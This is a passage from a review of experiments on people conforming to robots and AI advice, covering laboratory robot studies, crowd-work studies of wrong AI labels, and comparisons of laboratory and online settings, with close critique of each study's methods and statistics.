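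When asked why they had switched, 69% of the participants who saw the picks wrote that the robots were smarter or that a majority is usually right. None mentioned peer pressure, but on a rating scale they reported more pressure than the control group, and those who reported more pressure switched more often. Both rating-scale results hold only if a higher rating meant more pressure, although the paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree".

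Uncertainty alone can't explain why people followed these robots and not the earlier ones. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the adults in Brandstetter's experiment also resisted the robots when the lines were ambiguous. People who can't tell which line is longer still have no reason to think a small robot can see the difference better. In the card game, a fourth robot announced the correct answer after each round, which may have led participants to think robots would be good at guessing it.

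People who only want to be right would follow robots on some hard questions and ignore them on easy ones. Suppose a player thinks that one of two cards must be right and is 75% sure of their own, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. If three robots are each right 60% of the time and choose independently, their agreement gives odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of the other card. The player should switch, though only just. If all three robots run the same program, they count as one, and the player should keep their own card. People working alone judged Asch's lines correctly 99% of the time, so on that task even three independent robots that are each right 60% of the time should not change anyone's answer.

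In *Under Pressure*, Hertz and Wiese (2018) varied the type of task and how human-like the group was. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) summarizes the results: informational influence was similar for computers, robots and humans, while normative influence came mainly from humans. This division may not be complete. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues tested 63 people in another subjective game and concluded that robots cause both kinds of conformity.

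### A human majority against an AI voice

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared conformity to a human majority with conformity to a machine on moral questions. They recruited 165 people through an agency for experiments at a laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. Each participant judged 18 dilemmas, most about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In one, a man can slow a runaway railcar only by pushing somebody off a bridge into its path. Participants in the three experimental groups gave each answer aloud and then wrote it on an individual form.

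The first group joined a video call with six confederates, four of whom answered before the participant. The other two experimental groups heard a synthetic voice, which the researchers presented as an autonomous AI system analysing the same dilemmas. In fact, a hidden assistant played recordings, which is known as a Wizard-of-Oz procedure. One of these groups heard only a verdict, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without any influence. On 12 critical trials, the confederates or the voice gave answers chosen to contradict the control group's typical answers.

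| Group | Mean deviation (lower means more conformity, according to Venerina and colleagues) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI voice with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI voice without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

On this measure, the AI that gave reasons moved people about as much as the human majority did, and the AI that gave only a verdict moved them significantly less. The estimate behind the first comparison is imprecise, however. In the paper's table of comparisons, the difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.15. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.4, which is nearly the whole gap between the human majority and the AI that gave only a verdict.

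A bigger problem is that Venerina and colleagues describe their measure in two ways. They define a conformity rate, the share of critical trials on which a participant gave the scripted answer, but never report it. Instead, they analysed the average distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers, which they say they derived from the control group. If that description is literally true, a small distance would mean that the participant answered much like people under no influence, which is the opposite of conformity.

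Their interpretation makes sense if the "predicted" answers were the scripted ones, which they had written to oppose the control group's answers. The interviews support this reading, because people who heard the bare verdicts tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained or soulless. But if the literal description is correct, the order of the three groups is reversed.

Other details are hard to reconcile. The methods section describes a choice between two options, but average distances above 1 are impossible if the answers are coded 0 and 1. The appendix shows a scale from 1 ("Completely unacceptable") to 5 ("Absolutely necessary"), which must be what participants used. The methods section calls the scripted answers deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules even if more people die, while the discussion describes the AI as pushing people towards utilitarian answers, which save the most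 lives. The paper gives no value of the index for the control group, so readers cannot calculate a conformity effect. It also does not specify whether the index used spoken or written answers, which could completely change the result for the human-majority group.

The comparison of spoken and written answers doesn't depend on the index. Under human pressure, more than half of the spoken answers differed markedly from what the same people wrote. This would be expected from normative influence, in which people go along with the group aloud but keep their own opinion. With the AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. One participant who heard the bare verdicts explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

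Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasoning AI genuinely changed people's moral judgements. The written forms alone don't show this, because people who heard only the AI's verdicts also wrote the same answers they had given aloud, and the researchers say the AI hardly influenced them. Matching answers suggest that participants weren't hiding a different opinion, but only the disputed index can show whether their opinion had changed. Some may also have repeated their spoken answer on paper to be consistent, although this wish clearly didn't hold people in the human-majority group to their spoken answers. The researchers suggest that the change may last beyond the session, but they did not ask participants again later.

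The researchers interviewed 20 people from each experimental group and used their remarks to illustrate how people used the reasons, but did not analyze the remarks systematically. One participant said that the AI had given "something of a hint" but that the decision was their own. Others credited the reasoning AI with knowing moral norms. These remarks leave it unclear whether people found the arguments convincing or simply assumed that a voice that gave arguments was competent. Adding a group that heard irrelevant reasons could have distinguished between these explanations. The same uncertainty matters in safety review, where an LLM judge's explanations might help evaluators check its labels or only make the labels harder to reject.

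### Unanimous bots in a quiz

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment in which the instructions identified the machines as bots. In 2022, 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and six questions about economic policy, each with five possible answers. They answered the same questions again after seeing the answers of three bots, which agreed with each other on all but three questions. The bots had nicknames and AI-generated portraits, and each of their answers appeared after a short delay.

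For the factual questions, the researchers calculated an index for each student:

conformity = (switches to the bots' answer / chances to switch to it) − (switches away from the bots' answer / chances to switch away from it)

Suppose a student first disagrees with the bots on 12 questions and agrees on 8. If the student then adopts the bots' answer on 8 of the 12 and switches away from the bots' answer on 1 of the 8, the index is 8/12 − 1/8, or 54%. The average index was 63.4%. Students who had answered fewer questions correctly in the first round conformed more, as expected if they were using the bots as a source of information.

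The researchers had no group that repeated the quiz without bots, so the 63.4% may include effects other than the bots' influence. Careless answering can't explain it, because random guessing in the second round would score about 20% − 80%, or −60%. But the first round was an unpaid practice with 20 seconds per question, while the second round allowed 10 seconds and mainly determined earnings. Students who tried harder for money may have found more right answers on their own, which would look like conformity wherever the bots were right. The paper doesn't report how many questions the bots got wrong.

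On economic policy, students moved an average of 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position. For some students, the bots' position was a more extreme version of their own, and for others it was closer to the opposite one. The shift did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is evidence against a simple drift towards moderate answers, which would have made students seem to move towards the opposing bots and away from those on their own side.

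The researchers attribute the opinion shifts mainly to normative influence. When they later asked students to describe the "others" in the quiz, about 90% did not call them bots, and some described their personalities or politics. The students may have responded to the faces and names as if they belonged to people, or they may have forgotten the instructions. Either way, telling people once that an answer came from a machine did not ensure that they kept it in mind.

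### A robot with a wrong proof

The participants in the geometry experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues had much better grounds for rejecting the machine. Twenty-two students from one upper secondary class, aged about 16, worked on a problem with a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face. The last step required a theorem they had recently practised, by which one angle is twice the size of another. The robot insisted it was four times the size. Two experimenters sat in on each session, and one of them secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared set, including up to six arguments for the wrong answer. The students were told that the experimenters were there to watch for technical problems and hand out a short questionnaire.

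Every student gave some sign of knowing the right solution, 21 of them before the robot contradicted them. Three still accepted the robot's answer at once, 11 gave way during the debate, and 8 held out. The 14 who gave way were overreliant on the robot in the strict sense, because their own work contained the evidence against its answer. Of the 11 who gave way during the debate, 8 had voiced some agreement by the robot's second challenge.

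Age may partly explain why the students accepted a wrong answer that they could refute, when adults ignored robots on Asch's lines. The robot also argued for its answer, unlike the robots in the line experiments, and the researchers had drawn the diagram to make the wrong answer look plausible. A student who remembers a theorem can still worry about having misapplied it, but there is little room for such doubt when one line looks shorter than another.

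How far the students believed the robot is less clear. At the end, it asked them to choose between its solution and theirs, and González-Oliveras and colleagues acknowledge that some may have agreed just to finish the discussion. Immediately afterwards, students who had given way during the debate rated the robot's mathematical knowledge higher than before, while those who had resisted rated it lower. About ten minutes later, before anyone had told the students that the robot was wrong, the gap between the two groups had largely closed, although the final question was worded differently.

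The experiment had no control group. A classmate or a page of text with the same arguments might have persuaded just as many students. The students who resisted had rated their mathematical ability higher beforehand and reported using chatbots less, but these patterns come from 19 students and need testing on a larger group.

### What the laboratory itself adds

In a laboratory, the person who introduces the machine also vouches for it. In the study by Vollmer and colleagues, the experimenter addressed the robots as Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with each of them, as with the participant. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have deferred to the robots because an adult had given them authority. The same influence exists outside the laboratory, where a reviewer gets the machine from an employer. Unlike an experimenter, the employer keeps working with the reviewer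 and may know how many of the machine's labels the reviewer has overturned.

Many laboratory machines also have a voice, a face or a body. Michał Klichowski, Colin Holbrook and Paul Robinette all used robots, and Robinette's guided people through a staged evacuation. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers found that people conformed significantly more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that communicated in text. A safety reviewer usually sees a label and a percentage, so results from talking machines may overstate the social part of the influence. On the other hand, the participants could give the task their full attention. The geometry students spent 6 to 11 minutes on a single problem in a quiet room, while a moderator with a full queue may have only seconds for each post and therefore more reason to rely on the machine.

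Participants may also respond to demand characteristics, which are cues about what the researchers hope to find. The geometry students heard that they were helping to test how well a robot could solve problems with people. A polite volunteer might agree with the robot to help the test succeed. In the Heidelberg quiz, the researchers advertised only a "Quiz Show" so that students would not expect a study of conformity. But students could easily have guessed the purpose when they saw the same questions again with the bots' answers.

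Guessing an experiment's purpose can also make people more defiant. One player in the card game reported going against the robots once or twice because of "feeling manipulated". The Heidelberg researchers think their students' familiarity with experiments probably made them conform less than other people would. Demand characteristics may therefore raise or lower measured deference, and researchers often can't tell which.

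Comparisons within one laboratory are more reliable than the rates themselves, because cues that affect two groups equally cancel out. Both of Venerina's AI groups heard a synthetic voice with the same introduction, so these features can't explain the difference the reasons made. Laboratories also let researchers compare what people say aloud with what they write privately, and ask them about it minutes later, whereas a log of accepted and rejected labels contains neither private answers nor explanations.

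Laboratory conformity rates are a poor guide to how often working reviewers defer, partly because laboratory machines make so many mistakes. The robots in Asch-style experiments are wrong on most trials, and participants can see it. In the card game, the robots' first choice was wrong in three of the six critical rounds, and players learned the correct answer each time. After switching to the robots' card and finding it wrong, players followed the robots in only 29% of the next critical rounds, compared with 55% when the switch had been correct. These percentages are based on few switches, but the direction makes sense. By contrast, an evaluator with an accurate LLM judge rarely sees a wrong label, and may never find out that it was wrong.

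## Crowd-work experiments on conformity to machines

Adults in laboratories mostly ignored robots that misjudged the length of a line, since they could see the right answer. Crowd workers have conformed more often, even though their tasks were also easy. Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson hired workers to classify images that they could classify perfectly without help, and showed them plainly wrong labels that supposedly came from an AI. A substantial minority followed the labels, although they were working from a task page with no robot or group of strangers present, for a client they would probably never meet.

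### Wrong labels on easy images

*What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020) reports initial results from Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers chose simple perceptual judgments, in which a machine's mistakes are relatively visible, and gave workers misleading advice that appeared to come from AI calculations. The advice was highly persuasive, even compared with recommendations attributed to a crowd.

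*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023) reported three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong algorithmic recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Workers were also more likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than an identical one from humans.

These rates are simple to interpret because the images were easy. Almost nobody would choose the wrong label unaided, so nearly every worker who gave the AI's wrong answer must have deferred to it. These workers also overrelied on the AI in the strict sense, because the evidence against its label was on the screen.

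Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, extended the work to four studies and 1,445 workers. Earlier researchers had attributed overreliance to confidence in the AI's superior judgment or to a wish to save attention. Liel and Zalmanson proposed normative pressure as a further cause and traced it to the legitimacy that algorithms have in social and work settings. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that the discomfort partly mediated the conformity.

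The published rates measure different things. AIMLAB, Zalmanson's research group, puts conformity in the four experiments at 19% to 26.5% of participants, whereas the 2023 figures are shares of tasks. If 100 workers each see five wrong labels and 20 of them follow one label each, 20% of participants have conformed, but conformity has occurred on only 4% of tasks. If the same 20 workers follow all five labels, both figures are 20%. An organisation that wants to know how many wrong labels its reviewers will accept needs the share of tasks.

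### What discomfort and impact reveal

A mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that operates through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. In a hypothetical example, workers follow a wrong label 10 percentage points more often when it is attributed to an AI than when it is attributed to a person. Attributing the label to an AI also adds one point to their rating of how uncomfortable they feel disagreeing with it. Among workers shown the same source, each extra point of discomfort goes with 4 percentage points more conformity. On these figures, 4 of the 10 points operate through discomfort and the other 6 have some other cause.

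The claim that discomfort causes conformity is the weak step in the argument, because researchers can randomly assign which workers see an AI's name on a label but not which workers feel discomfort. A worker who suspects that they have misread the image may feel uneasy about contradicting the AI and may also follow it. In that case, doubt would cause both the unease and the conformity, without any social pressure.

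Disagreeing with an AI seems to make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment with 440 people in which confidence fell after an AI's advice contradicted them, and fell further among those who rejected the advice. People should lose confidence when they receive contrary evidence, so the drop need not come from discomfort with disagreeing. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and a machine they believe to be 70% accurate contradicts them, their confidence should drop to 63%. People who switch end up with an answer that matches the machine's, so their confidence would be expected to fall less.

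Liel and Zalmanson's other main finding, reported in both 2023 and 2025, was that workers conformed less when they perceived the real-life impact of their decisions as high. This is more informative about motives, because it would be odd if workers had simply believed the AI. The most probable label for a picture is the same whatever the stakes. Some of the workers who followed the AI when little seemed to be at stake must therefore have been able to do better, and either hadn't looked properly or had seen the right answer and not given it.

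### Pay, rejection and approval ratings

The way platforms pay crowd workers gives them a practical reason to submit answers they think are wrong. On Mechanical Turk, a client called the requester posts a job at a fixed price, such as 10 cents per image. After a worker submits an answer, the requester either approves it and pays, or rejects it and pays nothing. The platform tracks the share of each worker's answers that requesters have approved, and other requesters often use this approval rating to decide who may take their jobs.

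A rejection can therefore cost a worker much more than the pay for the job. A worker with 980 approvals out of 1,000 submitted answers has a rating of exactly 98%. If the next requester rejects ten answers, the worker loses a dollar in pay and the rating falls to 97.0%. That shuts the worker out of every job that requires 98%, and it takes 490 approvals in a row to return to that rating.

Requesters usually don't know the right answers in advance, so to check the work they may mix in a few items with known answers, or give the same item to several workers and compare the results. A worker who gives an honest but unusual answer can fail that comparison. According to Vice's *Underpaid Workers Are Being Forced to Train Biased AI on Mechanical Turk*, low-paid workers often have to agree with the majority or risk losing jobs. One worker, whom Vice calls Riley, said that a lot of the work "felt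 very forced". Riley was among more than 6,000 people who labelled the emotional effect of artworks for a system called ArtEmis.

Prolific gives workers more protection by setting a minimum pay rate and limiting the grounds on which researchers may reject a submission. But researchers on both platforms use past approvals to find people who take the work seriously. Many workers with excellent records have learned to give the answers clients expect, so an experiment that admits only such workers may overstate how readily people in general conform.

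### Rival explanations for the conformity

Workers may take an AI label on the task page to be the requester's own opinion. If a worker is certain that a picture shows a dog but the AI has labeled it a cat, the worker has to guess how the requester will check the answer. The worker might expect a 20% chance that the requester will compare it with the AI's label, a 10% chance that somebody will look at the picture, and otherwise no check. "Cat" is then the safer answer, even if the worker has no particular respect for the AI. This could also explain why workers followed an AI more than they followed other people, if they took the AI to be the requester's system and the people to be workers like themselves.

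Fear of rejection is compatible with normative influence, which includes following others to avoid the consequences of disagreeing, but it changes where the pressure comes from. Liel and Zalmanson's account allows for this, since they trace the pressure to the standing of algorithms within structures such as a workplace. If evaluators fear for their pay, a manager can promise that nobody will be penalized for overturning a label. Unease about contradicting a computer would be harder to remove. An experiment could separate these two motives by guaranteeing half the workers payment and approval whatever they answer.

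Workers may also conform to save effort, since copying a label is quicker than looking at an image. Effort alone can't explain the difference between AI and human advice, because copying either takes the same effort. But workers who plan to skip looking at some images would sensibly do so when they trust the label's source more. The drop in conformity when impact seems high also fits this motive, since people have more reason to look when the answer matters. A decide-first design can largely rule out effort-saving, because workers who have already answered save little effort by switching.

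Workers may also be unsure what the task requires. When an AI has labelled a dog as a cat, the job might be to name the animal, or it might be to approve the AI's output unless something is badly wrong. Crowd jobs often have strange categories and short instructions, and workers have no colleague to ask. Telling them that a decision has real consequences would make it clearer that the client wants the true answer, so this explanation also fits the finding about impact. To test it, researchers could later offer workers a bonus for naming what the picture showed. Anyone who first agreed with "cat" and then wrote "dog" had seen the right answer the first time, much like the participants in Venerina's human-majority group who wrote down different answers from the ones they had spoken.

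A scripted error can be so blatant that workers suspect a trick. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, avoided this by using only real mistakes from image-recognition models. They asked 175 adults 32 questions, such as whether an animal was a leopard or a jaguar, or which of two photographs showed more people. Eight questions came without a recommendation, and on the rest the model's recommendation was wrong half the time. Participants followed wrong recommendations even on tasks that people usually got right alone. On some questions, participants also had to watch short videos about the model, including its estimates for that question, which made them follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. They followed wrong recommendations even when the estimates were nearly tied, which should have made them cautious.

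These questions were harder than Liel and Zalmanson's, so participants had more reason to doubt their own judgment. The models also answered 72% to 93% of such questions correctly in general, so anyone who learned this from the videos had reason to expect better than the 50% accuracy they got. The experiment therefore shows that people follow genuine machine errors, not just scripted ones, but it does little to explain why workers would follow a wrong label on an image they can classify perfectly.

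Liel and Zalmanson have good evidence that belief in the AI's superior judgment doesn't fully explain why workers conformed. Their evidence that workers felt pressure from the AI itself is weaker, because workers who were worried about the requester or unsure of the instructions would also report discomfort at disagreeing.

### When someone reviews the use of AI

Social pressure can also push people away from a machine's advice. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 US residents on Prolific. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After each choice, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images that people find hard and miss some that look easy.

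Everyone received $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. To learn whether they had won, they had to join a video call of a minute or two with a researcher. Half of them also learned in advance that the researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review had no effect on their pay, so any change in behaviour had to come from how they felt about it. The reported effects imply the following results:

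| | Call about the bonus only | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Expecting a review made people defer less and made them less accurate. Even those who expected no review deferred too little, since always taking the AI's answer would have made them right 85% of the time. Their switch rate of 79% was still far above the 11% among the dermatologists who rated skin lesions. This is unsurprising, since they were looking at blurred pictures and knew that the AI was good at the task.

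Over 100 rounds, the review led to about 4.5 fewer switches and 2.7 fewer correct answers, so at least three in five of the switches people didn't make would have corrected a mistake. Almog calculates that the answers people kept in these cases were right only about 25% of the time, assuming the AI was as accurate there as it was overall. If the AI was less accurate when it disagreed with a participant, as it probably was, the answers they kept were right less than 25% of the time.

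Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Those expecting a review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was concentrated among non-white participants, while white participants showed no response. Only about 84 participants were non-white, so a larger study needs to confirm this result.

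Some participants may have taken the announcement as a hint that the researcher disapproved of relying on AI, which would be a demand characteristic. Almog accepts that people may have responded to the researcher's authority, but argues that the experiment was meant to study this response, provided the wording was neutral. The sample may understate the effect, because people who dislike being watched had good reason to avoid a study that required a video call.

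Workers in Liel and Zalmanson's research felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI, while those in Almog's felt uncomfortable about a person seeing how often they agreed with one. Whether social pressure pushes people to accept or reject a machine's advice therefore depends on what they think the observer wants. British immigration caseworkers who must explain every rejected recommendation have a reason to accept the machine's advice, whereas evaluators whose manager counts how often they adopt its label have a reason to reject it. Almog's results suggest that these evaluators may reject good advice along with bad.

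### The same opinions from AI and from people

Another online experiment compared AI and human advice without making either plainly wrong. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, asked 354 adults in South Korea to make eight judgments on scales from 1 to 10. Some were about quantities, such as the number of blue shapes in an image or the length of a person's stride, and others were about interpretation, such as whether a person in a picture seemed cautious or flexible. After each judgment, participants saw four similar opinions, rated their credibility and answered again. For 167 participants, the opinions appeared with the names and logos of well-known AI services. The other 187 saw the same numbers with common Korean names and icons of people.

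Lee and colleagues measured how much closer each participant moved to M, the mean of the four opinions:

conformity = (|first answer − M| − |final answer − M|) / (|first answer − M| + |final answer − M|)

If someone first answers 3, sees opinions with a mean of 7.2 and changes to 5, their distance from the mean shrinks from 4.2 to 2.2, and the index is (4.2 − 2.2)/(4.2 + 2.2), or 0.31. The index is 0 for someone who doesn't change their answer. It is not comparable with the weight of advice, because moving exactly halfway to the mean gives a weight of 0.5 but an index of 0.33.

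People conformed slightly more to the AI services than to the human sources. The difference was 0.05 on an index from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.10. The analysis accounted for credibility ratings, so higher ratings for the AI services don't explain all of the difference. Lee and colleagues also analyzed each kind of task separately and found a significant difference only for counting shapes, which people probably expect computers to do well. That comparison was exploratory, and when they tested directly whether the difference depended on the task being objective or subjective, they found no reliable sign that it did.

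Participants also completed questionnaires about loneliness and how often others ignored or excluded them. Those who felt more excluded conformed less to the AI services, but their conformity to people did not differ. If people followed AI to feel accepted, we would expect excluded people to follow it at least as much as others do. Lee and colleagues tentatively conclude that people treat AI more as a source of information than as company. They did not induce feelings of exclusion, so some other trait of these participants may explain the pattern. They also acknowledge that their design can't separate social conformity from ordinary advice-taking.

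These results agree with Liel and Zalmanson's finding that people follow an AI more than they follow humans who give the same advice. Zhong and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, but they had told their workers that the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate. Lee's participants had to judge how much each source knew. They were also comparing famous brands with four strangers, and a group of named experts might have influenced them as much as the brands did. The preference for AI may therefore be mostly a belief about who is likely to be right, and clear information about accuracy may remove it.

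### Careless answers and chatbots

Most crowd workers are unsupervised, and some click through a job without reading it. When there are only two labels, a worker who clicks at random gives the AI's wrong answer half the time. If 10% of the workers in an experiment do this and everyone else ignores the AI, workers will appear to follow 5% of the wrong recommendations, although none of them deferred. A control group that sees no recommendations solves the problem if it has the same share of random clickers, since its error rate will also be 5% and the measured conformity effect will be zero. Using more labels also helps, because with 16 categories, as in Almog's task, a random first answer would match the AI's only about 6% of the time.

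Copying a recommendation is easier for careless workers than clicking at random. When they copy it, the machine changes their answers, so this is deference and belongs in the conformity effect, but it involves no judgment of the AI or discomfort about contradicting it. Researchers who want to study those motives try to exclude careless workers, and the rate they report can depend heavily on how they do it. In an invented example, 200 workers each see one wrong label. Of the 160 careful workers, 16 follow the AI, while the other 40 workers copy whatever they see. The conformity rate is 28% with everyone included and 10% with all the careless workers excluded.

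| Workers kept in the analysis | Number kept | Number who followed the AI | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Those who pass an attention check that catches 30 of the 40 copiers | 170 | 26 | 15% |
| Those who label the image correctly | 144 | 0 | 0% |

Nobody would knowingly use the last rule, but it shows a difficulty with easy tasks. Researchers often identify careless workers by their wrong answers to easy questions, and in these experiments such answers also count as conformity. Checks for carelessness must therefore use items without a wrong recommendation. Researchers should apply the same checks to every group and report the conformity rate before and after exclusions. For an organisation that hires crowd workers to review labels, the rate before exclusions may be more useful, because its workforce will also include some people who copy the machine's answers.

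Excluding people who answer very quickly has a similar drawback, because copying the machine's answer is fast. It can also remove good workers. In Almog's experiment, first answers took about 14.5 seconds on average, and accuracy was 2.2 percentage points lower for each additional 10 seconds, even after controlling for image noise. People who recognised a blurred bear probably did so at once, while those who took longer were mostly guessing. A minimum time suited to a long chatbot answer could be much too long for a picture.

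Another problem is that workers can now ask a chatbot for the answer. On an easy image, the chatbot will usually give the right label, and a worker who submits it will seem to have rejected the experimenter's incorrect AI recommendation on their own judgment. This would make people look more independent than they are. If workers in the control group used a chatbot, their answers would no longer be an unaided baseline, and the experiment would be comparing two machines. A worker might even leave the whole job to an AI agent that reads the task page, including the recommendation, and the researchers would then be measuring the agent's conformity. These problems could affect newer experiments, but not Liel and Zalmanson's 2020 results, which predate ChatGPT.

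Attention checks offer little protection here, since a capable model can pass many of them. Almog used a stronger safeguard, a video call that participants had to join with their camera and microphone on. Only eight people who finished the task failed to join. The call confirmed that each account belonged to a real person, but not that this person had sorted the 50 images without help.

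## Studies run both in the laboratory and online

The laboratory and crowd-work results above can't be compared directly, because the tasks, machines and participants all differed. Liel and Zalmanson's workers labelled easy pictures for pay, while the geometry students argued with a talking head. Three research programmes allow a closer comparison, since each used a similar task in person and online. People deferred much more in person in two of them, and somewhat more online in the third.

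### An AI that names a suspect

Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, told 1,500 people in an online survey about a Facebook function that did not exist. It would supposedly let users point a phone at a stranger's face and see how many Facebook friends the person had and how often they posted. He then asked participants to imagine a police officer in a room with six people, one of whom was a terrorist who would kill everyone in a minute. The officer scans the six faces, and the participant decides whom the officer should "eliminate". The scan showed the following pattern:

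| Suspect | Facebook friends | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many | Average |
| B | Average | Few |
| C | Average | Average |
| D | Few | Average |
| E | Average | Many |
| F | Average | Average |

Klichowski expected people to look for something unusual and therefore to avoid C and F. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the scan results. Almost none of them picked C or F, and 34% picked E. The other half also read that an AI had named C. In that group, 35% picked C and 24% picked E, so the conformity effect was about 35 percentage points.

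Suspect F provides a check on careless answers. F's data were the same as C's, so people who clicked at random would have picked the two equally often. Participants who saw the AI's verdict still avoided F, so they picked C because of the verdict. Klichowski asked everyone who picked C why, and all of them said it was because they trusted the AI.

Following the AI's choice was not clearly a mistake, although Klichowski calls that choice absurd. The scan gives almost no evidence of who is a terrorist, and an average number of friends doesn't make anyone innocent, so each suspect has about a 17% chance of being the terrorist. If a participant thinks the AI is right even 30% of the time, perhaps because it has information that the screen doesn't show, then C has a 30% chance and each of the others has a 14% chance, which makes C the best choice. One participant wrote that AI "has access to virtually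 everything on the net". The 35% therefore measures deference, but not overreliance in the strict sense, because no evidence on the screen cleared C.

Klichowski was concerned that people might not think their answers through in a questionnaire, so he ran a second experiment with a robot. He built a humanoid that looked like Sophia, a well-known talking robot, and scripted its behaviour. Each of 55 participants first saw a presentation about Sophia, including a filmed interview. A researcher then took the participant to the robot, chatted with it, gave it a police badge and a replica pistol, and asked it to find the terrorist. After about ten seconds, the robot named C and said it would shoot that person if the situation were real. Participants then filled in a questionnaire that asked whether they agreed and, if not, whom they would choose. More than 85% agreed with the robot.

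Chance doesn't explain the gap between 35% online and 85% in the laboratory. About 750 people saw the verdict online, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 38%. The laboratory sample was much smaller, but its interval of 74% to 92% is still far higher.

The wording of the question might explain the whole gap. Online participants picked one of six suspects, while those in the laboratory said whether they agreed with a choice the robot had already made. Suppose that, after hearing the verdict, 35 out of 100 people would pick C and 65 would pick someone else. If 50 of those 65 also consider C a reasonable guess, they may well say they agree. The same 100 people would then produce 35% on the online question and 85% on the laboratory question.

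A control group would have helped, but everyone in the laboratory heard the robot before answering. The online control group can't replace one because its members answered a different question. A laboratory control group would have needed the open question, since there is no obvious way to ask people whether they agree with a verdict they haven't heard.

The laboratory sample had 52 women and 3 other people, all aged 19 to 22. Online, about four in five participants were women, and ages ranged from 18 to 73. The share of women can explain only a little of the gap, because even if no man online had followed the AI, the rate among women online would have been about 44%. Age could matter more, and the answers of online participants aged 19 to 22 would show whether it does.

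The robot's performance may also have persuaded people, and so may the researcher who stood beside it and treated it as fit to play a police officer. When the researchers later told participants that the robot's choice made no sense, the participants replied that it must have known something humans could not. They seem to have meant this, although they had already endorsed the choice and may have wanted to be consistent. Klichowski acknowledges that the study had a poor gender balance, relied on one kind of task and was not replicated.

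### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used almost the same task in the laboratory and online. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four images carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, learned a robot's opinion, and answered again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile at the site.

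The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed with half of each person's first answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been correct.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, for course credit | 423 US adults on Prolific, for $4.50 |
| Average age | 21 | 42 |
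| Women | 78.5% | 42.8% |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Average confidence in first answer (0 to 100) | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Switched after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In both settings, people switched to the robot's answer in most disagreements and became much less accurate. When the robot agreed with them, they changed their answer only 1.2% of the time in the laboratory and 2.2% online. The chance to reconsider therefore probably caused few of the switches by itself, although the robot's agreement may have reassured some people who would otherwise have changed their answers.

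The switch rate was 9 points higher online. Each person faced six disagreements, so the rates are based on about 810 decisions in the laboratory and 2,540 online. If the decisions were independent, the 95% intervals would run from 55% to 62% and from 65% to 69%. The true intervals are wider because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

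Online participants may have deferred more because they found the task harder. In the laboratory, the images were shown on a wall and measured 55 by 45 cm, while online participants saw them on whatever computer they had. People who are less accurate have more reason to follow advice. If everyone believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, then by the formula given earlier, someone who is 72% accurate should expect it to be right in 61% of their disagreements, and someone who is 65% accurate should expect it to be right in 68%.

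This explanation requires online participants to have noticed that they were doing worse, but they reported being just as sure of their first answers as the students, despite being 7 points less accurate. They also rated the animated humanoid robot only slightly higher for intelligence, giving it an average of 4.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.86 from the students who saw the same animation in the laboratory. Difficulty may still have contributed, since a general confidence rating is a coarse measure, but these figures don't support it as the main cause.

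The online participants were twice as old on average and more often men, so the setting is not the only remaining explanation. Holbrook and colleagues also excluded online participants who said they had not taken the task seriously, but excluded laboratory participants only for technical problems. Both datasets are public, so other researchers could compare students and online participants who were equally accurate and equally confident. That would mostly resolve the difficulty problem, but not the differences in age and recruitment.

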